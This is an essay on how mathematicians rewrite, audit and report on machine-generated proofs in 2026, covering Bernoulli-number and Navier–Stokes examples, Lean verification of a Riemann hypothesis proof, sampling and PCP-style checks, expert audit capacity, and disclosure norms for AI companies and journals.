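For *Almost All Primes Are Partially Regular*, Chen, Cummins and colleagues (2026) gave their system AxiomProver a theorem in ordinary language, and it returned a Lean statement and a complete proof of about 3,500 lines. They had no prose proof to improve, and they then wrote the paper without AI.

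The theorem concerns the Bernoulli numbers, B₂ = 1/6, B₄ = −1/30 and so on. A prime p is regular if it divides none of the numerators of B₂, B₄, …, B₍ₚ₋₃₎, and Kummer proved Fermat's Last Theorem for regular exponents. The prime 691 is not regular, because B₁₂ = −691/2730. Chen and colleagues prove that almost all primes are partially regular, which means that p divides none of the numerators of the Bernoulli numbers with index at most √p/(log p)^α, for a fixed α > 1/2. For p = 691 this range ends before 12, so 691 is partially regular.

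The idea is to count the exceptions up to X by putting them all into one number. Let m be √X/(log X)^α, rounded down, and let P be the product of the numerators of B₂, B₄, …, B₂ₘ. Apart from finitely many small primes, every exception divides P. Standard estimates show that log P is at most a constant times m² log m. A number P has at most about log P/log log P distinct prime factors, and log log P is at least log m. The number of exceptions is therefore at most a constant times

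$$
m^2\le\frac{X}{(\log X)^{2\alpha}} .
$$

There are about X/log X primes up to X. Since 2α > 1, the exceptions are a vanishing share of them.

Chen and colleagues write that the Lean proofs do not, at first glance, resemble the account in the paper. Lean code spells out every side condition, case split and conversion between number types, and often follows whatever route the library makes convenient. More than 1,000 lines of the Lean code prove a bound on the denominators of the Bernoulli numbers, while the paper cites the von Staudt–Clausen theorem, which gives these denominators exactly.

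Even this theorem is more than the argument needs. For n ≥ 1 the Bernoulli numbers satisfy

$$
(n+1)B_n=-\sum_{j=0}^{n-1}\binom{n+1}{j}B_j .
$$

Suppose (j + 1)!Bⱼ is an integer for every j < n. Then n!Bⱼ is also an integer, and multiplying the equation by n! shows that (n + 1)!Bₙ is an integer. By induction, the denominator of Bₙ is at most (n + 1)!, which is enough for the estimate of P. A person can find such a shortcut by asking what each lemma is for, but people rarely ask that when they read code line by line.

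### The Navier–Stokes manuscript

Specialists believed OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result because the Lean code compiled, but few could learn from the paper. James Maynard told NPR in September that it had been "very difficult to really extract any human understanding" from the proof. Javier Gómez-Serrano complained that the paper did not show which parts were important, which were routine and how the idea could be used elsewhere. Tristan Buckmaster, who had been working on the problem with Levent Alpöge, called it "a terribly written paper". He was also unhappy with the writing in his own heavily AI-influenced preliminary results, which he had rushed out in response.

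A readable account appeared within about two months. Lei and Ren (2026) rewrote the first part of the construction in September in *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part I*, and *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part II* (2026) followed in November. The construction starts with a flow that is symmetric about an axis and whose core shrinks to a point as time t approaches 1. On the central plane, the square of the core's size is proportional to 1 − t (*Self-similar swirl between contracting porous walls*, 2026).

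This flow satisfies the Navier–Stokes equations only approximately. Part of the error vanishes so quickly as t approaches 1 that a smooth external force, which this version of the problem allows, can account for it. Rapidly oscillating pulses, the subject of Part II, cancel the rest. Lei and Ren introduce a new linear model to explain the core more clearly, but claim no original mathematics.

Other specialists were already studying the solution in September, so NPR's headline that humanity had learned nothing so far was soon outdated. *Regularity of asymptotically axisymmetric solutions to the 3D Navier-Stokes equations* (2026), for example, examines what general properties of OpenAI's construction imply when the force is analytic, meaning that a power series describes it near every point.

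### What models can do

Models can already do some of this work with an expert in charge. In *Extending the Córdoba-Martínez-Zoroa IPM Blow-Up to Uniformly Space-Time Smooth Forcing* (2026), mathematicians used Claude to identify the key elements of an earlier human proof about fluid in a porous medium. Claude and Codex then wrote most of the text, kept track of the constants and formalised the new argument in Lean. But the mathematicians came up with many of the ideas that simplified the proof, just as Sawin supplied the main simplification of the unit distance proof.

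Models can also find known theorems. ChatGPT helped Alon and colleagues find a reference for the bound on h. Their coauthor Victor Wang thinks the unit distance model probably drew on the work of Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna, but its paper did not use their theorem to simplify the construction. Recognising that a theorem makes part of one's own proof unnecessary seems harder than finding the theorem.

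First Proof's referees found the exposition weaker. Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the age of AI*, expects it to improve but warns that a proof can be too polished. In human writing, an apologetic remark or an unusually careful lemma shows readers where the author struggled, and a polished text lacks these clues. People still edited OpenAI's paper on the Riemann zeta function for readability before the October release, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*.

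A model could help most by explaining why obvious approaches fail, because it may have tried them. Arul Shankar read the unit distance model's chain of thought and found that it had gone through a vast array of ideas, mostly looking for a counterexample. Outsiders seldom see such a record.

These are individual cases in which experts could correct the model. They don't show how well a model would rewrite a proof that no expert understands.

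### Whether the new proof has to match the old one

A rewritten proof doesn't have to match the original if experts have checked it completely. Nine mathematicians have put their names to the rewritten proof of the theorem about unit distances, so the theorem no longer depends on the model's version. Alon and colleagues also record the main differences between the two proofs, so a reader interested in what the model did is not misled.

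A rewritten proof can rely on the original's Lean check only if it matches the code that Lean checked. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes code already differs from its paper in places, and Lei and Ren's linear model is another change. The Lean check therefore doesn't establish that their account is correct, so the account still needs refereeing like any other paper.

The safest solution is to formalise the new argument, as the mathematicians who worked on the porous medium problem did. If only one lemma has changed, an auditor can start there. For the shorter argument about Bernoulli numbers, she could ask a model to prove this:

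```lean
theorem bernoulli_den_le (n : ℕ) :
    (bernoulli n).den ≤ (n + 1).factorial := sorry
```

She would then put the proved lemma into AxiomProver's file in place of the old bound and adjust the estimates that use it. If the file compiles and the main statement is unchanged, the shorter argument proves the same theorem.

### Who should do the work

OpenAI said it released the October manuscripts to "enable further progress in mathematics", according to Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026). Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* reports that an independent advisory group at the Institute for Advanced Study had urged AI companies to release results promptly and disclose the model, prompts and computing power used. OpenAI left out the prompts and the exact computing time for each problem,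 according to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, but promised better citations and exposition in future. It also plans to fund workshops on understanding AI-produced results.

Companies have a good reason to release proofs quickly, since people working on a problem need to know if it has been solved. But Vaishnavi Sundararajan told The Indian Express that companies should not release a deluge of unverified proofs and expect researchers to do the "unpaid labour" of checking them.

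Tao raised a broader objection in "Math 2.0", a lecture at Caltech on 9 October, arguing that "blind optimization of problem-solving alone" now harms the long-term health of mathematics. He compared open problems to lighthouses, which guide people exploring the landscape but are not their destinations. The lessons from failed attempts can be worth more than the solution, and people may never make those attempts if a machine solves the problem first. About a dozen problems in his own field had been solved, but he had not had time to read all the proofs, according to Kiến Thức's *Nhà toán học hàng đầu phải giấu ý tưởng vì sợ AI*.

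Tao wants AI to help people develop methods and explain complicated proofs. When he repeated the lecture at UCLA on 16 October, he argued that AI should strengthen people's understanding of problems as well as solve them, as ITHome's *陶哲轩警告：人类把思考交给 AI，危险可能很快到来* reports. He has also proposed automatically generated libraries of rough proofs for people to refine, according to The Decoder's *Terence Tao says AI drives idea generation cost to near zero*. So he doesn't object to rough proofs being public, but his rule of thumb is that a result should not be published unless its authors show they can give a clear, expert-level talk on it.

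Applying this rule to every release would hide some correct, formally verified theorems. The rule makes more sense for journals, while a repository can hold rough proofs if it labels them clearly. Someone still has to turn those rough proofs into ones fit for a journal. In May, nine specialists did this for a famous problem with a short proof, and Wang thought people might have been less willing to check the details if the argument had been a bit longer. Volunteers are unlikely to do the same for 372 families of results. OpenAI has the money to pay specialists and the records of its model's failed attempts, so it should do or pay for much more of this work.

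## Auditing part of a long derivation and reporting it

The unit distance proof was short enough for people to read and understand, but some proofs are so long that nobody will ever read them in full. An auditor of such a proof checks part of it, leaves the rest to software, and has to tell other people which part the software checked.

### Proofs that nobody has read in full

Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson completed their proof of the Kepler conjecture in 1998. Twelve referees reviewed it for *Annals of Mathematics*, and after four years they said they were "99% sure" it was correct, according to Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es*. That figure is hard to use because readers can't tell from it which parts the referees had checked or where they still had doubts.

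Hales announced his formalisation project, Flyspeck, in January 2003 and finished it in August 2014. Yu and Jia say the formal proof has hundreds of millions of primitive inferences. They consider 1,000 inferences an hour a generous reading speed. At that speed, a person reading 2,000 hours a year would need 150 years to read 300 million inferences.

The problem about Pythagorean triples asks whether one can colour the positive integers red and blue so that no three numbers with a² + b² = c² have the same colour. A suitable colouring exists for the numbers up to 7,824, and a short program can check it. No colouring works up to 7,825, and the 200-terabyte certificate is the proof of that. A program has to replay the certificate, but people can check how the question became a logical formula. Write rₙ for "n is red". Each triple then contributes two conditions:

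$$
(r_a\lor r_b\lor r_c)\;\land\;(\lnot r_a\lor\lnot r_b\lor\lnot r_c).
$$

For example, the constraints on 3, 4 and 5 require at least one of these numbers to be red and at least one not to be red. So the part a person has to audit is about one line long, although the proof is among the largest ever produced.

For quantum Yang–Mills theory, the physicists' committee checked the formal theorem and relied on Lean to check the proof. The 1,147-page written proof builds on techniques Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s, as Mint reports, so specialists at least know where to start reading. Peter Woit points out in *The Shepherds Release the Flock* that the manuscript also covers quantum chromodynamics, the theory of quarks and the strong force, and a theory with the symmetry group SU(5). He describes the committee's assessments of these two parts as highly incomplete, so anyone who cites the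 manuscript needs to specify which part they are citing.

The Riemann hypothesis has the most detailed record of checks. Alpöge released Lean code because a printed proof would be far too long for anyone to check, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*. Kevin Buzzard had published four questions to ask about any Lean proof eight days earlier, so nobody could suspect the checkers of choosing tests to suit this one. He asked whether the statement is correct, whether the code compiles, whether it proves exactly that statement, and whether it exploits a flaw in Lean.

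All 175,187 files compiled. ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann* reports that an independent rebuild on a machine with no network connection reproduced all 61.5 billion bytes of the exported proof exactly. The kernel nanoda accepted the proof in 28 minutes, using 80 threads. The joint statement by the Lean and mathlib communities, reprinted in IT之家's *Anthropic 数学家 AI 攻克黎曼猜想？* (2026), mentions two further checkers, con-leche and con-ron. Each has a formal proof, relative to set theory, that it cannot accept a false proof. This also covers the risk of a contradiction in Lean's own logic.

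### Whether a shorter proof exists

A proof that people cannot read may not have a shorter version. Bachman, in *The Leiden Declaration*, asks what would happen if the Riemann hypothesis were true but its shortest proof were 10 billion lines long. This is logically possible, and some short theorems provably have only enormous proofs.

Suppose there were a computable function f such that every theorem of length n had a proof of length at most f(n). A computer could then decide whether any given statement S is provable. It would calculate f for the length of S, list every text up to the resulting length and run the kernel on each. If the kernel accepted none of them as a proof of S, then S would have no proof.

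No computer program can decide, for every statement, whether it has a proof. Assume that the axioms never prove that a program stops when in fact it runs forever. If a program does stop, a record of its run proves that it stops, so a test for provability would also be a test for whether programs stop. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no such test exists. It follows that no computable bound on proof length holds for every theorem, because a program could otherwise test provability by checking every possible proof within the bound.

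This doesn't tell us anything about a particular theorem. Take the five-state Turing machine, a table of ten instructions, that runs for 47,176,870 steps on an empty tape before it stops. The record of the run is a proof that it stops, with more than 47 million lines. But the machine is really working through a sequence of numbers that starts at 0. After x comes

$$
\frac{5x+18}{3}\ \text{ if } x \text{ is a multiple of 3},\qquad
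\frac{5x+22}{3}\ \text{ if } x \text{ leaves remainder 1},
$$

and the machine stops if x leaves remainder 2. The sequence is 0, 6, 16, 34, 64 and so on up to 12,284, which leaves remainder 2. Once someone has proved that the machine follows this rule, the rest is 14 small calculations.

Yu and Jia think AI provers may already be producing proofs that cannot be made much shorter. They cite speed-up theorems from proof theory, but these show only that such proofs exist, not that machines tend to find them. Given a proof, a computer could in principle check every shorter text to see whether it also proves the theorem, but there are far too many to check in practice. Nobody knows whether a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would need 17 million lines or 17 pages. The speed-up theorems also concern a fixed set of axioms. Kurt Gödel showed that a stronger system can shorten some proofs by more than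 any computable function, though a reader then has to trust the stronger system.

All of this is about understanding. The kernel checks a long proof in the same way whether or not a short one exists.

### Reading steps at random

Suppose a written proof has 10,000 steps, exactly one is wrong, and the whole argument depends on it. An auditor who reads 500 steps at random has a 5% chance of including the bad one, and a lower chance of finding it, since she may read it and miss the mistake. To have a 95% chance of including it, she would have to read 9,500 steps, almost the whole proof.

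A clean sample should therefore barely change her mind. If she thought at the outset that there was a 20% chance of such an error, then after 500 good steps the chance is

$$
\frac{0.20\times 0.95}{0.20\times 0.95+0.80}\approx 19.2\%.
$$

A mathematician who audits part of a derivation learns more if she knows where errors tend to be. Suppose an error, if there is one, has a 50% chance of being in the 500 steps that look hardest. If she reads those steps carefully and finds nothing, the chance that the derivation contains an error falls to about 11%. She is also more likely to find an error if there are several independent ones. With ten scattered at random, 500 steps would include at least one about 40% of the time.

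Yu and Jia make the same objection to sampling in huge computer searches, where even billions of samples cover a negligible fraction of the cases. Yet for the Pythagorean triples proof, they propose giving each reader a fragment small enough to check and replacing the rest with cryptographic hashes, short codes that change if the data change. The hashes let the reader confirm that nobody has altered the missing part since its publication, but not that it was valid in the first place, so she still depends on a program that has checked everything.

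Random reading is much more useful for questions of degree. Suppose an auditor wants to know how many of a paper's lemmas match their Lean versions. If 5% or more did not match, a random sample of 60 would have more than a 95% chance of including a mismatch. A sample of 60 with no mismatches is therefore good evidence that at least 95% of the lemmas match, however many there are. It would not show that the proof is valid, because one bad lemma can ruin a proof, but a kernel can settle validity without sampling.

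### Spot checks that find a single error

Encoding a proof differently can make random checks reliable for validity too. In 1992 Sanjeev Arora, Shmuel Safra and others proved the PCP (probabilistically checkable proof) theorem. It implies that a computer can rewrite any fully formal proof in a longer form that a checker can test by reading only a fixed number of randomly chosen bits. The checker always accepts the encoding of a correct proof. If the statement has no proof of the claimed length, the checker rejects at least half the time, whatever text it is given. After 20 independent tests, the chance of accepting such a statement is less than one in a million.

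The trick is to spread every error over the whole text. Here is a simplified version. For each of the 10,000 steps, let eᵢ be 0 if the step is valid and 1 if it is not, and consider the polynomial

$$
E(x)=e_0+e_1x+e_2x^2+\dots+e_{9999}x^{9999}.
$$

We calculate modulo a prime p of about a billion. If every step is valid, E is zero everywhere, but any wrong step makes E a non-zero polynomial of degree at most 9,999, which is zero at no more than 9,999 of the billion possible values of x. A checker who evaluates E at one random x will therefore detect an error more than 99.99% of the time, whereas a single wrong step in the original proof was visible at only one place in 10,000.

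The hard part of proving the theorem is stopping a dishonest author from supplying a table of zeros instead of the true values of E. The real constructions also test that the table comes from a polynomial and that the polynomial describes the proof.

Encoding a proof this way is of limited use to an auditor, because the proof must first be fully formal, and a kernel can then check it directly. For the Riemann hypothesis, that check took less than half an hour on a large machine. The encoded version is also useless to a reader, because its bits don't correspond to steps of the argument.

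Related techniques could still help when a publisher wants to keep a proof secret. A zero-knowledge proof convinces people that a computation took place without revealing its inputs. *microlean macrolean* (2026), a student report from MIT, tests two ways to certify formal proofs this way. One uses a checker for a small purpose-built language, and the other runs an existing Lean checker inside a virtual machine that produces zero-knowledge proofs. Both worked, though each ran into limits of the current tools. With better tools, OpenAI could have published the formal Yang–Mills statement in October, along with evidence that it had a proof, while the committee studied the rest. Outsiders could then have started debating the statement right away.

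### How many audits experts can do

Software can check validity quickly, so the main constraint is the time of people who can judge meaning. If a field's experts have H hours for audits in a given period and one audit takes a hours, in Kallel and El Louadi's notation, they can audit H/a claims in that period.

Suppose 20 people in a field know the mathematics and read Lean well, and each can spare 100 hours a year. H is then 2,000. If an audit takes 40 hours, they can do 50 a year. If 300 claims arrive each year, 250 go unaudited, and the backlog reaches 1,000 after four years. OpenAI reported an inference cost of less than $2,000 per problem for its August results, so money will not limit the number of claims for long. At 40 hours each, the 372 problems in the October release would take one person more than seven years of full-time work, though they cover many fields.

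Kallel and El Louadi assume that H will not grow and that a will not approach zero. They accept that more mathematicians will learn to read formal code over the coming decades, but they think experts' capacity is fixed for the next few years.

The assumption about a is the weaker of the two. It took almost no time to check the meaning of Alpöge's theorem, because mathlib already had a one-line statement that experts had vetted. Even local definitions need a full check only once. Suppose that 30 of the 40 hours go on definitions and 10 on the theorem itself. If the 300 claims share ten sets of definitions, auditing them all takes

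$$
10\times 30+300\times 10=3{,}300
$$

hours instead of 12,000. The 20 experts could then audit 170 claims a year instead of 50. They would still fall behind, but much more slowly.

H is not quite fixed either. Specialists will put other work aside for a famous problem, but they are unlikely to do so for hundreds of obscure ones. Dozens of people compiled the proof of the Riemann hypothesis within about a day, although compiling a file takes little expertise.

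AI systems may also add auditing capacity. The Lean FRO, which develops Lean, runs a library called Tau Ceti. Mathematicians choose the targets, AI agents write the proofs, and AI reviewers judge every contribution against public rubrics. If an AI reviewer approves a bad definition, it creates a problem for everyone who builds on that definition. It seems safer to let models prepare an audit, for example by listing the local definitions and proposing test cases, and to leave the verdict to a specialist. If that cut an audit to 10 hours, the 20 experts could do 200 audits a year.

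Not everything needs an audit, either. In 1979, De Millo, Lipton and Perlis quoted Stanislaw Ulam's estimate that mathematicians published 200,000 theorems a year, and added that most were ignored. Experts can leave a correct but useless theorem unaudited with little harm, provided it is labelled as unaudited. Problems arise when someone wants to rely on a claim and nobody is free to read it, so a field with limited hours should first audit the results that people are citing.

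### Saying what an audit found

Most audits of long proofs will be partial, so the wording of the report matters. Sienicki and Sienicki use four categories of findings to summarise 18 assessments of OpenAI's August results.

| Finding | When to use it | Example from the August results |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed error | The auditor has a false statement, an invalid inference, a violated hypothesis or a counterexample that others can reproduce | None still stands in a main result |
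| Unresolved gap | A necessary step lacks enough justification for anyone else to verify it | Possibly some limits in Chapter 8 |
| Omission in the exposition | A missing calculation can be filled in without changing the claim | The optimisation in Chapter 10 |
| Incomplete verification | The auditor did not check deeply enough to judge | Some analytic estimates in Chapter 1 |

The last category is the easiest to leave out because it describes the auditor's work rather than the proof. Without it, readers tend to assume the proof has no errors because the auditor found none.

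Chapter 8 shows how the categories work in a difficult case. It proves Ehrhart's volume conjecture, which bounds the volume of a convex body whose only interior point with whole-number coordinates is its centre of mass. One assessment recommended minor revisions. The other recommended major revisions because the chapter treats several limits and positivity conditions too briefly for anyone to verify them independently. Neither found an error. Sienicki and Sienicki classify the chapter as incompletely verified, with possible gaps, and refuse to average the two recommendations. This is right, but the report should also state that the doubt is about the written argument, since the theorem has a complete formal proof.

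They treat later research just as carefully. A paper by Liu on when Ehrhart's bound is attained builds on the inequality but does not check its proof. Two papers on non-sofic groups (groups that finite permutations cannot approximate) are better evidence for Chapter 3. Fournier-Facio used the same technical criterion to construct a different source of examples, and Kun and Thom studied OpenAI's mechanism and derived new non-sofic groups from it. People who reuse an argument like this have to understand it, so they might well have noticed an error, though neither paper checks the chapter line by line.

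The 18 assessments are weaker evidence than 18 independent reviews would be. They cover all ten chapters, but Chapters 4, 6 and 9 have only one each. Sienicki and Sienicki stress that they counted documents, not independent reviewers, and the archive does not always show whether AI wrote or assisted with a report. They also organised and contributed to the review project, including the audit of Chapter 6, so they were partly assessing their own work. They disclose this and have published the underlying reports. Their summary is a reasonable guide to what reviewers looked at, but readers should check the individual reports before relying on a verdict.

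For future audits, they recommend a standard header that gives the exact version of the manuscript and the Lean code, the date, the reviewer's expertise, what the reviewer checked, any use of AI and any unresolved dependencies. The lost overbar in Chapter 6 is a good reason to add the format of the file that the reviewer read.

### Levels of assurance

Kallel and El Louadi propose four levels for machine-generated claims:

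1. A kernel has checked the proof.
2. A kernel has checked the proof, and the publisher has separated the statements so that others can audit them.
3. A named expert has audited the statement.
4. An expert has audited the statement, and someone has argued in print that it means what the original question meant.

They put OpenAI's August results at the second level. They say the unit distance result in effect reached the fourth, although it had no formal proof when the experts published their version. The scale handles this case poorly because it combines evidence about validity with evidence about meaning, and it has no level for a proof that experts have understood but no kernel has checked. The Riemann hypothesis presents the opposite problem, since its statement is well vetted but nobody understands the proof yet.

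It would be more informative to report separately on validity, meaning, the match between code and prose, the steps and the idea. For the Riemann hypothesis on 22 November, such a report might read:

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Validity | Several independent checkers accept the exported proof, which uses only Lean's three standard axioms |
| Meaning | The theorem is mathlib's statement of the hypothesis; the communities' certificate does not cover the generalised version |
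| Match | Alpöge published a four-page note with the code, so there is no full written proof to compare |
| Steps | No person has followed the whole proof |
| Idea | Alpöge says he has not yet mastered the mathematics around the argument |
| Checks in progress | Two further runs with Lean's official kernel |

Alpöge's admission comes from Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The last row comes from a public log that Andrew Sutherland of MIT kept while the checks were running. A log like this lets others repeat a check or add a missing one. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo repeated the checks and found no error, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026).

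An auditor may need to add one more row when a company has advertised a result. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish the formal theorem, the theorem in the manuscript and the achievement that the publisher claims. *Secret Unified Physics Slop* quotes OpenAI's October announcement, which described "a unified completion of the Standard Model of particle physics". Woit calls this fraudulent because the SU(5) construction has no Higgs field, which gives particles their masses in the Standard Model. An auditor doesn't have to use that word, but she should report that the field is missing, even if every formal theorem in the release is valid.

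### What publishers should disclose

Kallel and El Louadi want publishers to report how many problems they attempted and abandoned, how they selected the problems, and what the whole effort cost, including failures. They also ask for the human hours spent on formalisation and on reviewing the statements, the names and qualifications of the people who reviewed them, and a list of the local definitions, which a program can extract from the code. The August release gave a cost per problem but not the number of problems attempted.

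The number of attempts affects how much readers should trust the results. Suppose a company's internal checker accepts every correct proof and 2% of wrong ones. If the company produces correct proofs for 300 of 400 problems and wrong proofs for the rest, it publishes two wrong proofs alongside the 300 correct ones. If it attempts 4,000 problems and still gets only 300 right, it publishes 74 wrong proofs, about one in five of the total. The two releases would look similar to a reader who didn't know the number of attempts. A kernel removes most of this problem for validity, but a similar calculation applies to mistranslated statements, which a kernel accepts.

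Disclosing who read the statement is equally important. Kallel and El Louadi think reading it should be a named job, with credit and, where possible, pay, because nobody is currently responsible for it. They want journals to require this reading for formalised results and to record who did it. In many fields the only candidates may be people who have worked with the author, so a journal should also ask about conflicts of interest.

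### Declarations, advisers and journals

Mathematicians have started to agree on some general principles. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, which a working group published in June 2026, starts from the values of mathematical research, including the view that proofs give understanding as well as the highest degree of certainty. It calls for transparency, disclosure, human responsibility and independently verifiable results, and asks people to consider whether protecting these values "may be worth a delay in obtaining results". Bachman objects that the declaration says little about proofs that no human can comprehend. The criticism is fair, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis has made it more pressing, although it is too early to say that this proof is beyond comprehension.

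OpenAI announced the advisory group at the Institute for Advanced Study on 21 September, ten days after 25 Fields medallists published a statement that criticised the "misaligned goals" of AI companies and mathematicians. The group, which includes the Fields medallist Martin Hairer, advises on how to review and release results. According to NPR, OpenAI said the group would have no say in how fast the company pursues new results, so OpenAI alone controls the rate of new claims, which determines whether experts can keep up.

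The group called for OpenAI to publish the details of the Yang–Mills result immediately, but the physicists' committee kept the manuscript for another few weeks because its members, as quoted in Hindustan Times, "would like to be convinced that it is correct". An early release might have spread a wrong proof, but OpenAI had already announced the result, so withholding the manuscript only kept outsiders from checking it. A committee that wants time to study a proof should ask the company to delay the announcement as well.

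After the Kepler case, the editors of *Annals of Mathematics* adopted a policy on computer-assisted proofs. Referees check the human part in the usual way, but for the computer part they may examine how the authors guarded against errors instead of checking every line. This division would also suit a machine-written Lean proof if the referees treated the formal statement as the human part. The Leiden Declaration refers to related material from the International Mathematical Union's Committee on Publishing, the Society for Industrial and Applied Mathematics and the American Mathematical Society.

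The Clay Mathematics Institute has the strictest rule. Before it considers a proof for a Millennium Prize, the proof must appear in an eligible publication, at least two years must pass, and mathematicians must generally accept the proof. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis therefore cannot qualify before late 2028, no matter how many kernels accept it. Somebody must first turn its 17 million lines of Lean into something that a journal can publish.
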